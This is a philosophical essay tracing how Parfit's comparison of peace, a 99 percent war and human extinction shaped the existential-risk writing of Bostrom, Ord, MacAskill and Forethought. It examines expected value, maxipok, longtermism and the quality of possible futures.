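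Lowering the threshold also had no clear effect on priorities. Participants rated extinction prevention against five other issues on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers mean a higher priority for preventing extinction. The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning about expected value, which multiplies how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. The training made no difference to the ratings, but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent.

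The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but those priorities do not look very fixed when the two experiments are compared. The average rating in the second was about −0.7 with or without training, well below the average in the first, although the researchers ran the two only two months apart, recruited Americans from the same website and used nearly the same scale. The order of the questions differed, and people in the second experiment had to estimate the chance of extinction before they gave their ratings, but this may not be why the averages differed.

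None of these surveys asked people to compare extinction with a catastrophe that some would survive. Coleman and colleagues leave that comparison to later research. ORI plans nationally representative surveys on both extinction and lesser global catastrophes as part of *The End of the World*, an American project running from May 2025 to April 2028.

Coleman and his colleagues also asked Americans why extinction would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first is close to Parfit's argument from science, art and moral progress, so the public may be more sympathetic to that argument than the answers to his comparison suggest.

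A poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, describes a further test in which people chose between two histories with equal numbers of people and equal happiness. They preferred a million people at a time for 300,000 years to a billion at a time for 300 years. The two are equally good on the total view. If participants accepted that happiness would be the same in both, they must value the length of human history for some reason other than total happiness, as Frick and Bennett do.

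## How Bostrom turned extinction into existential risk

The early history of existential risk as a field suggests that it did not originate with Parfit's three outcomes, although its writers often quote the passage. Several people reached Parfit's conclusion before him or independently. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave the field its name and central definition, wrote his first two papers on the subject without mentioning Parfit.

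### The passage before it was famous

Mogensen cites 1978 papers by Gregory Kavka and Sikora, as well as Parfit's book, for the argument from the number of future lives. Sagan made his estimate of 500 trillion future people independently in 1983, and a 2008 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) still used his figure to convey how much would be lost in extinction. Worry about extinction is much older. Thomas Moynihan's history *X-Risk* (2020) traces the discovery that humanity could die out back to the Enlightenment, and Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) also begins long before Parfit.

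The philosopher John Leslie is the clearest link between Parfit and the later field. Parfit thanks him for comments on a full draft of *Reasons and Persons*, so Leslie probably read the comparison of the three outcomes before publication. In 1996 he published *The End of the World*, a survey of possible catastrophes from deadly diseases to high-energy physics experiments. His main argument is about how likely extinction is, while Parfit's is about how bad it would be.

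Leslie relied on the *doomsday argument*, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter originated. Leslie (1999) explains in *Risking human extinction* that about ten percent of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity died out soon, our place in the order of births would be fairly ordinary, but if it settled the galaxy, we could easily be among the earliest 0.001 percent. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person picked at random from all of history would have a one-in-two chance of being among the first 100 billion in the first case, and a one-in-2,000 chance in the second. Someone who reasons as if they were picked this way, and initially gives the smaller total a 1 percent probability, should raise it to about 91 percent.

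If the argument works, it counts against the long future Parfit hoped for, and counts more strongly the longer that future is. Bostrom thinks the argument may be sound in theory but that our actual situation does not meet the conditions for applying it.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) never names Parfit, but it thanks Leslie for comments, calls his book excellent, and recommends its fourth chapter to readers who want more on the ethics of extinction. Parfit may therefore have influenced Bostrom indirectly. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) has a similar link to Parfit. It doesn't mention him either, but it thanks John Broome, whose comments had solved many of Parfit's problems twenty years earlier.

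The 2002 paper grew out of a talk in April 2001 at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, where nanotechnology was a main interest. This setting had little to do with population ethics. When Bostrom posted a draft, the institute published his note describing it as an attempt to get a better view of what he called "existential risks". In the paper, he ranks the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable cause of extinction, ahead of nuclear war.

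In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny, then a doctoral student in health economics, argued that preventing very improbable events could be worth a great deal because it would protect all future lives. He also estimated the cost-effectiveness of defending the Earth from asteroids. He listed Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* among his references.

By 2012 writers were using the passage as they do now. *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), a post on Carl Shulman's blog, opens with it and then turns to an interview with Luke Oman about nuclear winter. The quotation omits both of the groups that Parfit said would share his view, as does the one in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the first of his three main papers on the subject to quote the passage. Bostrom accurately introduces it as a point similar to his own. By then the field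 already had a definition and a research programme, and Parfit's passage became its best-known illustration.

Bostrom's argument also differs from Parfit's in four ways:

- it concerns any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and not only extinction;
- it counts people and digital minds throughout space, and not only people on Earth;
- it multiplies the value at stake by small probabilities;
- it ends in a rule about what to do.

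### From extinction to lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims could recover. A global risk is *endurable* if humanity could recover from the damage or find ways to cope, and *terminal* if it could not. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

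He divides them into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- in a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster;
- in a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with far greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives;
- in a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is an extremely narrow part of what would be possible and desirable;
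- in a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

Only a "bang", Bostrom's term for sudden extinction, matches Parfit's third outcome, in which everyone dies. The second, in which 99 percent die, would be endurable if the survivors recovered and terminal if they didn't. Parfit's comparison doesn't include one kind of existential disaster.

| What happens | Place among Parfit's outcomes | Bostrom's classification |
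|---|---|---|
| Peace, and humanity fulfils its potential | (1) | No existential disaster |
| A permanent world dictatorship that kills few people | None | Crunch or shriek |
| A 99 percent war, followed by recovery | (2) | Global but endurable |
| A 99 percent war, with no return to modern technology | (2) | Crunch |
| A war that kills everyone | (3) | Bang |

Bostrom imagines the dictatorship as a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. If it stops humanity from ever becoming posthuman, the result is a crunch. If an intolerant government takes control of a posthuman world and allows only a small part of the good things that world could contain, the result is a shriek. The regime has to be permanent to count as an existential risk. Bostrom says a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely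 horrible but endurable.

Parfit's outcomes differ only in how many people a war kills, so a permanent dictatorship without a war would count as peace, the outcome he ranks best.

Suppose that the dictatorship destroys 80 percent of the value that later history would otherwise have had, and that a war that kills 99 percent of people destroys an expected 10 percent. If the future is vast and we add up its value, the dictatorship is about eight times as bad as the war, even if it kills nobody, because the billions of deaths in the war add little to the total loss.

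Parfit took it for granted that extinction was the worst of his three outcomes, but Bostrom's wider list includes regimes that could be worse. In one, an *upload*, a mind copied from a brain into a computer, makes itself vastly more intelligent and then runs the world to suit itself. He thinks that in the worst case the result would be worse than worthless.

Bostrom adds the premise that it matters how much of its potential humanity fulfils, not only whether it survives. Parfit's reasoning partly supports this. If extinction is so bad because we lose the rest of history, it must also be very bad to lose most of what would have made that history good. But Parfit's two groups, who agree about extinction, could disagree about dictatorship. Bostrom's example of a misguided world government is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers keep people content with drugs and conditioning and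 suppress serious art and science. People who value the ideal goods would think such a world had lost nearly everything that matters, while a Classical Utilitarian who considered only life on Earth might think it had lost little, or even prefer it.

The concept also contains an assumption about technology that Parfit never makes. If people lived on Earth for a billion years in a just society, with great art and science, but never became posthuman, their future would be as good as any that section 154 describes, yet it would be a crunch by the 2002 definition. Bostrom accepts this implication and writes that without technology our chance of avoiding existential risk would be nil. In 2013, he replaced the four classes with plainer ones: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Stagnation still means that humanity never reaches technological maturity.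 This definition makes sense if the potential we could lose includes settling space, which is why the first change depends on the next.

### From one planet to a supercluster

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. He assumes that it has about 10¹³ stars, and that advanced nanotechnology could use the resources around each star to run a computer capable of 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings would add little. The calculation is then:

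10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds at any one time.

If each mind lives for a century, every century in which nobody has settled the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ lives.

Bostrom also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

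In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom uses "waste" to mean what is lost by delaying space settlement. Later writers mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean what would be lost by never settling space, as the EA Forum notes in its entry on the term. Bostrom concludes that the risk of never settling space matters far more than the delay.

His 2013 paper starts with a scenario closer to Parfit's. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives, or ten quadrillion. For the whole accessible universe, Bostrom gives lower bounds of 10³⁴ years of biological human life and 10⁵⁴ years of experience for digital minds, the latter equivalent to about 10⁵² ordinary lives.

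To rely on the largest figures, we need several more premises:

- our descendants can reach other stars, and nobody else has already claimed them;
- computers can have conscious minds whose welfare counts as much as ours;
- their lives would be worth living.

Bostrom calls the last assumption weak, meaning easily satisfied, because people commonly suppose that even present lives are worthwhile and because any civilization able to settle a supercluster should be able to provide decent conditions. But a civilization with that power could also create misery on the same scale, if it wanted to or didn't care.

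Parfit's passage neither supports nor excludes any of this. He says that the Earth will remain habitable for "at least" another billion years and doesn't mention other planets. He later mentioned, in *On What Matters* (2011), that our descendants could spread through the galaxy.

These figures add very little support to Parfit's ranking. Unless recovery is nearly certain, the ratio of the second difference to the first is about the same whether the future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵².

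The figures also matter much less to people who value the ideal goods. Bostrom says his conclusion holds if we care about noble character, meaningful relationships and aesthetic appreciation as well as happiness, provided that a significant part of this value keeps adding up as the number of people grows. Someone who cares mainly about the highest achievements would not think a future with 10³⁸ composers a trillion times as good as one with 10²⁶. The figures become important when we multiply them by small probabilities.

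### Multiplying by small probabilities

Bostrom uses expected value (value multiplied by probability) to compare making technology arrive sooner with making it safer. Suppose a settled civilization could last a billion years and would produce the same value each year. Raising its chance of coming about by one percentage point is then worth one percent of a billion years, or 10 million years of civilization, which is as much as a 10-million-year delay would lose. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom claims that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same reasoning, getting there ten years sooner is worth no more than cutting the risk by one in 100 million.

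In 2013 Bostrom used much smaller probabilities. He counted only the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth and supposed that we could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁸, or 100 million lives. He concludes that even this reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

The added premise is that we should rank our options by expected value, even when the probabilities are very small and the stakes very large. The three-outcome passage contains no probabilities, so it cannot support this premise, but Parfit defends it in section 27 of the book, "Ignoring Small Chances". There he considers whether it is worth voting in an American presidential election when your chance of deciding the result is about one in 100 million. There were about 200 million Americans at the time, so the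 expected benefit of your vote is twice the average benefit to each American of the better candidate winning. It is therefore worth voting if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

Parfit allows that people may reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million risk of accidentally killing somebody, but thinks that a nuclear engineer must consider the same risk when a million lives are at stake. He adds that if each reactor component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, engineers who ignored such chances would soon cause one. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, people would run the risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent.

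Parfit therefore comes closer to Bostrom here than in the passage Bostrom quotes. He writes, "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored." But his smallest example is a chance of one in 100 million, and the chapter is about elections and public goods. He presents the reasoning as what consequentialists and altruists should accept, and he never applies it to human extinction.

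### A rule of action

Bostrom's rule, *maxipok*, is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He distinguishes it from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since some risk of extinction always remains, the worst case is always that everyone dies soon. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever is best if everyone will die soon, which Bostrom jokes means we should all start partying.

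Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. But in *Astronomical Waste* he says that for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and that they can replace the instruction to maximize expected welfare with "Minimize existential risk!"

That replacement is only approximate, because maxipok does not distinguish between better and worse okay outcomes. Suppose one policy has a 90 percent chance of avoiding existential disaster and, if it succeeds, leads to a future worth 50 units. Another has an 89 percent chance of leading to a future worth 100. If disaster is worth nothing, the expected values are 45 and 89, but the first policy ranks higher under maxipok. Critics have recently attacked this strict division of outcomes into disastrous and okay.

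Maxipok also requires that people can change the level of risk and that doing so is worth the sacrifices and damage involved. Bostrom applies the principle to a case in which a laboratory has invented machines able to build almost anything atom by atom, others will soon have them, and somebody will eventually use one to destroy the biosphere. He thinks that if a country refused controls and persuasion failed, other countries would have to force it to accept them, even by a preemptive strike. He adds that the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to people who were not to blame. Schell had feared that governments would use human survival in this way, to excuse acts they could not otherwise justify. The danger is greater because a government would have to act on its own prediction before anyone could see whether it was right.

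Parfit's text gives this change only limited support. He was interested in practice, and he begins Chapter 16 by calling the part of ethics about future generations the most important part, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". But in section 154 he ranks outcomes without saying what anyone should do, and he had not found the principle that would connect these rankings to what people should do.

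Bostrom shows how much the rule depends on the underlying theory. He calculates that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life in total. That harm is in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

He then asks whether people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. If each has a one percent chance of living a billion years, the expected gain is 10 million years per person, which makes the 40 years look trivial. But they benefit only if the technology arrives before they die, so they must weigh speed against safety, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

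In 2013 Bostrom also offered a non-utilitarian reason to protect humanity's future, which he took from Robert Adams, a critic of Parfit. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, a review of *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) strongly disagreed with the book's case for a more impersonal ethics. He preferred to base our concern for later generations on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the development of the arts and the hope for a more just society. These are nearly the same ideal goods that Bostrom left out when he quoted Parfit. Adams's reason supports trying hard to protect humanity's future, but it does not support multiplying 10⁵² lives by a tiny probability, because a shared project does not become more valuable in proportion to the number of people who take part in it.

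### Tiny chances of enormous value

Many people think that something has gone wrong when a tiny chance of a vast good outweighs everything else. Bostrom illustrated this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with an astronomical amount of happiness. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his word, the mugger can promise enough to make the exchange look worthwhile.

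The figures for digital minds raise the same worry. Suppose we think a future of 10⁵² lives has only a 1 percent chance of happening. The expected number of lives is still 10⁵⁰, and nearly all of the value at stake comes from a possibility we consider very unlikely. A project that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10³⁰ expected lives, and we would have to choose it over one that was certain to save everyone now alive.

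Parfit would reply that each chance "should be taken to be just what it is". This works well for reactors, where engineers can test components, and fairly well for elections, where several writers had arrived at similar estimates. But nobody can measure a change of one part in 10²⁰ in the risk of extinction. A project meant to lower the risk by that amount might just as easily raise it by the same amount, and if we have no reason to think one more likely than the other, the project's expected value is zero. So the objection succeeds against arguments that start from an enormous number and assume that any well-meant project must have some chance of helping.

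It is harder to say that small chances should never decide what we do. Suppose that we can save a thousand people for certain, and are then offered the chance to save ten times as many with a probability one percent lower. Most of us would accept, and would accept another exchange on the same terms. After about 1,375 such exchanges, the probability is one in a million and the number of people we might save is unimaginably large. To avoid ending up there, we must either refuse some exchange, and say that a one percent cut in probability matters more than *any* increase in the number of lives, or accept that each step is an improvement but the last option is not better than the first. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every theory faces a choice of this kind, and none of the options is attractive.

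The best defence of Bostrom is that his main conclusion does not need such extreme numbers. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the subject would deserve serious attention even at about 1 percent. He called these personal judgments, but if they are even roughly right, existential disaster is far more likely than the mugger keeping his promise. Any one project may still make only a small difference to the risk. But if a large international effort could reduce it by one in a million, then on the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁶ lives it would save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Parfit's engineers already have to take chances of one in a million seriously.

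The calculation still assumes that humanity would otherwise last for a billion years, which Thorstad's argument about continuing risk gives reason to doubt. It also requires evidence that the effort would work. Parfit's ranking doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or on whether a project is effective, so someone who rejects this way of choosing between policies can still agree with him that extinction would be by far the worst of his three outcomes.

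## How Ord and MacAskill used and revised the comparison

Parfit returns to the end of human history in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where he calls our own time "the hinge of history". He thinks that humanity is in the most dangerous period it will ever face, and that it will survive if people act wisely over the next few centuries. He says the most important thing now is "that we avoid ending human history". In the third volume (2017), he says a little more broadly that what matters most is how we respond to "various risks to the survival of humanity".

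These are claims about priorities, and Parfit makes none in section 154 of *Reasons and Persons*. A hundred pages earlier in the 1984 book, he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, but he did not connect this to the three outcomes.

Parfit also stopped confining the future to the Earth. By 2017 he thought that our "descendants or successors" could end the risks to humanity by spreading through the galaxy, over billions of years. Thorstad doubts this hope that a dangerous period will give way to a safe one. In 1984 Parfit wrote about the destruction of mankind, but his later mention of "successors" allows for the future to go well even after the last human being dies, if "supra-humans" have taken our place.

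Parfit now includes a sentence on suffering, which the 1984 passage leaves out. He writes that the lives of some of our successors might give everyone, including those who suffered most, reasons to be glad that the universe exists, though they would fail "to justify past suffering". This is more guarded than saying that later happiness outweighs earlier misery. On the same pages he says that rich people ought to transfer at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn to the poorest people in the world, but he does not say how to divide money between helping the poor and protecting humanity's survival.

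### Whether this is the hinge

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes a talk that Parfit gave at the Oxford Union in June 2015. Parfit said that we may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, and that this may therefore be the critical period in the history of the universe, not only of humanity. He also said that many things, such as a large asteroid, might soon end human history, but that nuclear war is probably not one of them. So by the end of his life Parfit doubted that a nuclear war would kill everyone, as it does in his third outcome.

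MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is probably false, at least in the sense he gives it. He defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources then. If our time is not unusually influential, people who care about the distant future should generally invest their money and let later people spend it. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, a tiny part of a future that may last billions of years.

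MacAskill admits that Parfit might not recognise this definition. Peter Singer observes in *The Hinge of History* that Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, not just this one. The loss if everyone died this century would be just as great whether or not the century was special, so the ranking of the three outcomes does not depend on the hinge claim. The advice to invest depends on humanity surviving, because a fund for later generations is worth nothing if there are none.

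### Ord's two wars

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who calls Parfit his mentor, retells the comparison in chapter 2 of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. He describes two wars instead of three outcomes. One kills 99 percent of people and brings a dark age lasting centuries, after which the survivors rebuild civilization to its former level. The other kills everyone. Ord says either would be the worst catastrophe in history, but that only extinction would also destroy the future.

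Ord stipulates that the survivors recover. This closes the gap in Parfit's inference, because *q*, the share of the future we should expect to remain after the smaller war, is now close to 1. But readers who know the comparison only from Ord therefore have no reason to ask how likely recovery is, although he discusses that elsewhere in the chapter.

Ord leaves out peace, which makes the claim weaker. Parfit's surprising claim is that killing the last one percent makes more difference than killing the other ninety-nine. Ord's readers have to agree only that extinction would be much worse than a war with survivors. Someone can accept that and still think, as most people did in Schubert's experiment, that the greatest difference is between peace and war.

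Ord follows Bostrom in what he counts as an existential catastrophe. If civilization collapsed worldwide, and people lost writing, cities and law and went back to living as they did before farming, the collapse would count only if they never recovered.

### Five grounds for concern

Parfit gave two reasons for his ranking, happiness and the ideal goods. Ord gives five grounds for wanting to prevent existential catastrophe:

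| Ord's ground | Is it in the 1984 passage? | What would a 99 percent war do, if people recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| The present: people alive now would die | Yes, but Parfit's ranking does not rest on it | Nearly all the harm that extinction would do |
| The future: most people and most achievements are still to come | Yes, this covers both of Parfit's reasons | Little harm beyond the delay |
| The past: we would abandon what earlier generations began | No | Interrupt their projects, which survivors could resume |
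| Civilizational virtue: neglecting the danger shows bad character in humanity as a whole | No | Reveal nearly the same faults as extinction |
| Cosmic significance: we may be the only moral agents in the universe | No, though Parfit adds it later | No lasting harm |

Under the heading of the future, Ord writes that most of the people who will ever live are probably not yet born, and that the greatest flourishing, the most just societies and the most profound discoveries probably also lie ahead. Parfit had kept these two arguments separate and assigned them to groups who disagree about what is valuable. Ord combines them, which makes the picture of the future more appealing but makes it harder to see how much of the case would remain for a reader who accepted only one.

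Ord argues that later people deserve equal concern because distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. If his wife fell ill at a conference in Kenya, he would care as much as if she fell ill at home in Oxford. Discounting well-being at a steady rate has the absurd implication that it would be better to spare one person a headache a million years from now than to save a billion people from torment a million years after that.

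Ord adds an argument from the past that Parfit did not make, though others had. Like Schell, he quotes Burke on the partnership between generations. He also quotes Seneca, who wrote in the first century that one lifetime was too short to study the heavens and that later generations would find out the rest. When Ord told his parents that he could never repay them for raising him, they answered that children pass such debts on instead of repaying them. He suggests that we may likewise owe the future something because of the hundred billion people who lived before us. He adds that extinction would end our chance to make amends for past wrongs, such as genocide and the destruction of ecosystems.

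Ord explains civilizational virtue by comparing humanity to a reckless adolescent who hardly thinks beyond next week. He thinks we can ask whether humanity has the prudence, patience and self-discipline we look for in a person. This appeal to virtue gives almost no support to Parfit's ranking. Leaders who start a war that could kill everyone have been equally reckless whether or not one percent of people survive it. The charge of imprudence also seems to presuppose that the future is valuable, since it is not imprudent to neglect something that does not matter.

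Parfit discusses cosmic significance in his later work. Ord writes that if we are alone, nobody else can understand the universe or steer any part of it towards what is right. For someone who just adds up happiness, being alone matters only because nobody would replace us if we died out. Others may think that the last moral agents anywhere have further value because they are rare, but it is difficult to say how much.

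### Whether Ord's case is independent of utilitarianism

Ord says he is most confident of the reasons that come from the present and the future. Concern for people alive now does not need utilitarianism. He imagines that astronomers find an asteroid with more than a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity later this century. Nobody would think it worth debating whether to build a defence. He concludes that people neglect existential risk mainly because they don't believe in the danger, not because they doubt its importance.

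That is persuasive, but we would build a defence just as quickly against an asteroid that would kill 99 percent of people. Concern for the living gives us a strong reason to prevent both of Ord's wars, but hardly any reason to think one much worse than the other. The grounds based on the past and on civilizational virtue do not depend on utilitarianism either, but to establish Parfit's ranking on their own, they would have to outweigh some 4.7 billion deaths, and Ord does not suggest that they do. Only the future can make the difference between 99 percent death and extinction "very much greater". The other grounds give more people a reason to want the risk reduced, and they support the ranking more weakly.

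Ord makes a similar trade when he answers philosophers who think that people lose nothing by never being born. He replies that all but the least plausible of these views still give us reason to prevent a permanent collapse of civilization, because later people would then exist and live badly. Almost anything that could kill everyone could also cause such a collapse, so he thinks the disagreement makes little practical difference. This is a good argument about policy, but it doesn't support Parfit's comparison of the three outcomes, because on these views the disaster worth preventing is a bad form of outcome (2).

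He also argues that even if we suspect the future will be bad on balance, we should keep humanity going until people know more, because the question is so important and our descendants will be better placed to answer it. This argument works only if they would be able and willing to act on a discouraging answer.

### From a difference in value to a duty

MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* (2022) gives extinction, collapse and stagnation a chapter each, and treats changes in a society's values separately. He expects survivors to rebuild, so he sees the long-term threat from a 99 percent war as mainly the chance that they would not. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) accuses him of a cavalier attitude towards injustice and of treating several existential risks as uncorrelated. If the second complaint is right, a 99 percent war is worse than his book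 suggests, because it could make a later plague or tyranny more likely. Ord allows for part of this, saying that a collapse would leave humanity more vulnerable to the next disaster.

The book argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a more demanding view in *The case for strong longtermism*. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after about a hundred years from now.

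To argue for this, they need to know what money can achieve as well as how outcomes rank. Their benchmark is bednets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate how much various projects would lower the risk of catastrophe, and multiply each reduction by three different estimates of the expected number of future beings.

| Use of $100 | Lives, if we expect 10²⁴ | Lives, if we expect 10¹⁸ | Lives, if we expect 10¹⁴ |
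|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The highest figure depends on space settlement or digital minds. The lowest leaves these out and corresponds to ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years. With that smaller future, neither asteroid detection nor pandemic preparation does more good than bednets. AI safety still does, but Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence supports their AI safety estimate.

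Parfit's billion years would multiply the last column by a thousand. Pandemic preparation would then save about 20 lives per $100, and asteroid detection would come out roughly level with bednets. A long future did little for Parfit's ranking, which depends mostly on recovery, but it can decide whether a particular project is worth its cost. (As Thorstad would point out, these figures also require that humanity not die of something else soon afterwards.)

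Greaves and MacAskill then move from which options are best to what we ought to do. They argue that on any plausible moral theory, including those that reject consequentialism, we ought to choose something close to the best option when it is enormously better than the rest, no serious moral constraint forbids it, and it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. They apply this to how a society or a donor spends money and to how a graduate chooses a career. Their argument would not justify the preemptive strike that Bostrom was willing to consider, because attacking a country is the kind of act that serious moral constraints forbid.

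Parfit's passage contains none of these further steps. A contractualist such as Finneron-Burns, for example, could accept his ranking and reject the last step.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case would rest on controversial population ethics if preventing extinction were the only way to help the far future. They answer that we can also affect how well later people live, for example by preventing a dictator or an AI system from taking permanent control of a large civilization. Many people would live in the future either way, and on most theories it matters whether their lives go well. This part of the argument does not depend on Parfit's ranking.

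### Surviving and flourishing

By 2025 MacAskill was mainly writing about the quality of the future. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, he distinguishes two quantities we could increase to make the future go better (MacAskill 2025). *Surviving* is the probability that we avoid extinction and other near-total losses of value this century. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we do avoid them, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

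MacAskill's illustration, which he says is close to his own view, puts Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent. The expected value of the future is then 80 percent of 10 percent, or 8 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk alone but making any surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. By this measure, the failure to flourish is 36 times as large a problem as the failure to survive. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

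The ratio is very sensitive to the percentages chosen for Surviving and Flourishing. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a ratio of 1.9 when Surviving is 65 percent and Flourishing is 50 percent, and 9,801 when they are 99 percent and 1 percent. The paper's own estimate is around 100.

These numbers don't change Parfit's ranking. If the best feasible future is worth 100 and we set aside later risks, peace with the future we should ordinarily expect is worth 10, a 99 percent war that leaves nine tenths of that future is worth 9, and extinction is worth 0. The difference between 99 percent death and extinction, which Parfit called very much greater, is still nine times the difference between peace and 99 percent death. But the difference between ordinary peace and the best feasible future is 90, ten times the difference between 99 percent death and extinction. Parfit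 lists peace as a single outcome, but most of what is at stake may be in the differences between peaceful futures.

This idea should be familiar to those of Parfit's readers who value the ideal goods. They never thought survival was enough, since they would also be disappointed if humanity lasted forever without surpassing what it has already achieved.

The figure for Flourishing is the weak point. If a very good but ordinary future is worth only 10 percent of the best feasible one, someone who maximizes expected value should trade it for an 11 percent chance of the best future and an 89 percent chance of painless extinction. Hardly anybody would accept that trade. The reason may be caution, or our inability to imagine how good life could be. But it may also be that a future without war, poverty or cruelty would already contain most of the possible value, in which case the largest difference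 is still between survival and extinction.

MacAskill still regards work on survival as roughly comparable in priority to work on making the far future better. Improving the future may be a problem 36 times as large, but he thinks it is much less clear how anyone could do that than how they could make the future safer.

### Which worlds need saving

Forethought also gives two reasons to think that preventing extinction does less good than it seems to. The first is that a world close to destroying itself is probably badly run. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a Flourishing of 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a Flourishing of 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. On average, Flourishing is 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent, as before. If we then learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe, we should be 95 percent confident that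 we live in the badly run world, and our estimate of Flourishing should drop to 1.9 percent. Preventing the catastrophe would then do about a fifth as much good as we had expected.

This bears on Parfit's comparison, though he does not discuss it. A world that comes close to a war that would kill everyone is atypical, and the future that war would destroy may be worse than average.

The other reason is that somebody might replace us. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilization if humans alone died out, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nothing from Earth did. In his last writings, Parfit relied on the opposite possibility, that we are the only rational beings. If we expect a replacement on Earth to achieve half of what humanity would have, the difference between 99 percent death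 and extinction is the greater one only if *q* is above 0.75, instead of 0.5. At a *q* of 0.9, it falls from nine times the difference between peace and 99 percent death to four times.

The series includes little about futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, explains in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that they left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they think them very unlikely. If some of these futures are realistic, extinction is not the worst outcome, and preventing the worst futures could matter more than reaching the best.

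### Against maxipok

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi apply the argument to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that we should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They describe a case in which following the rule leads to the worse choice. Terrorists will soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make every future century 5 percent less valuable by reducing moral diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. If the future is worth 100 without this government, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, but Maxipok still favours accepting it.

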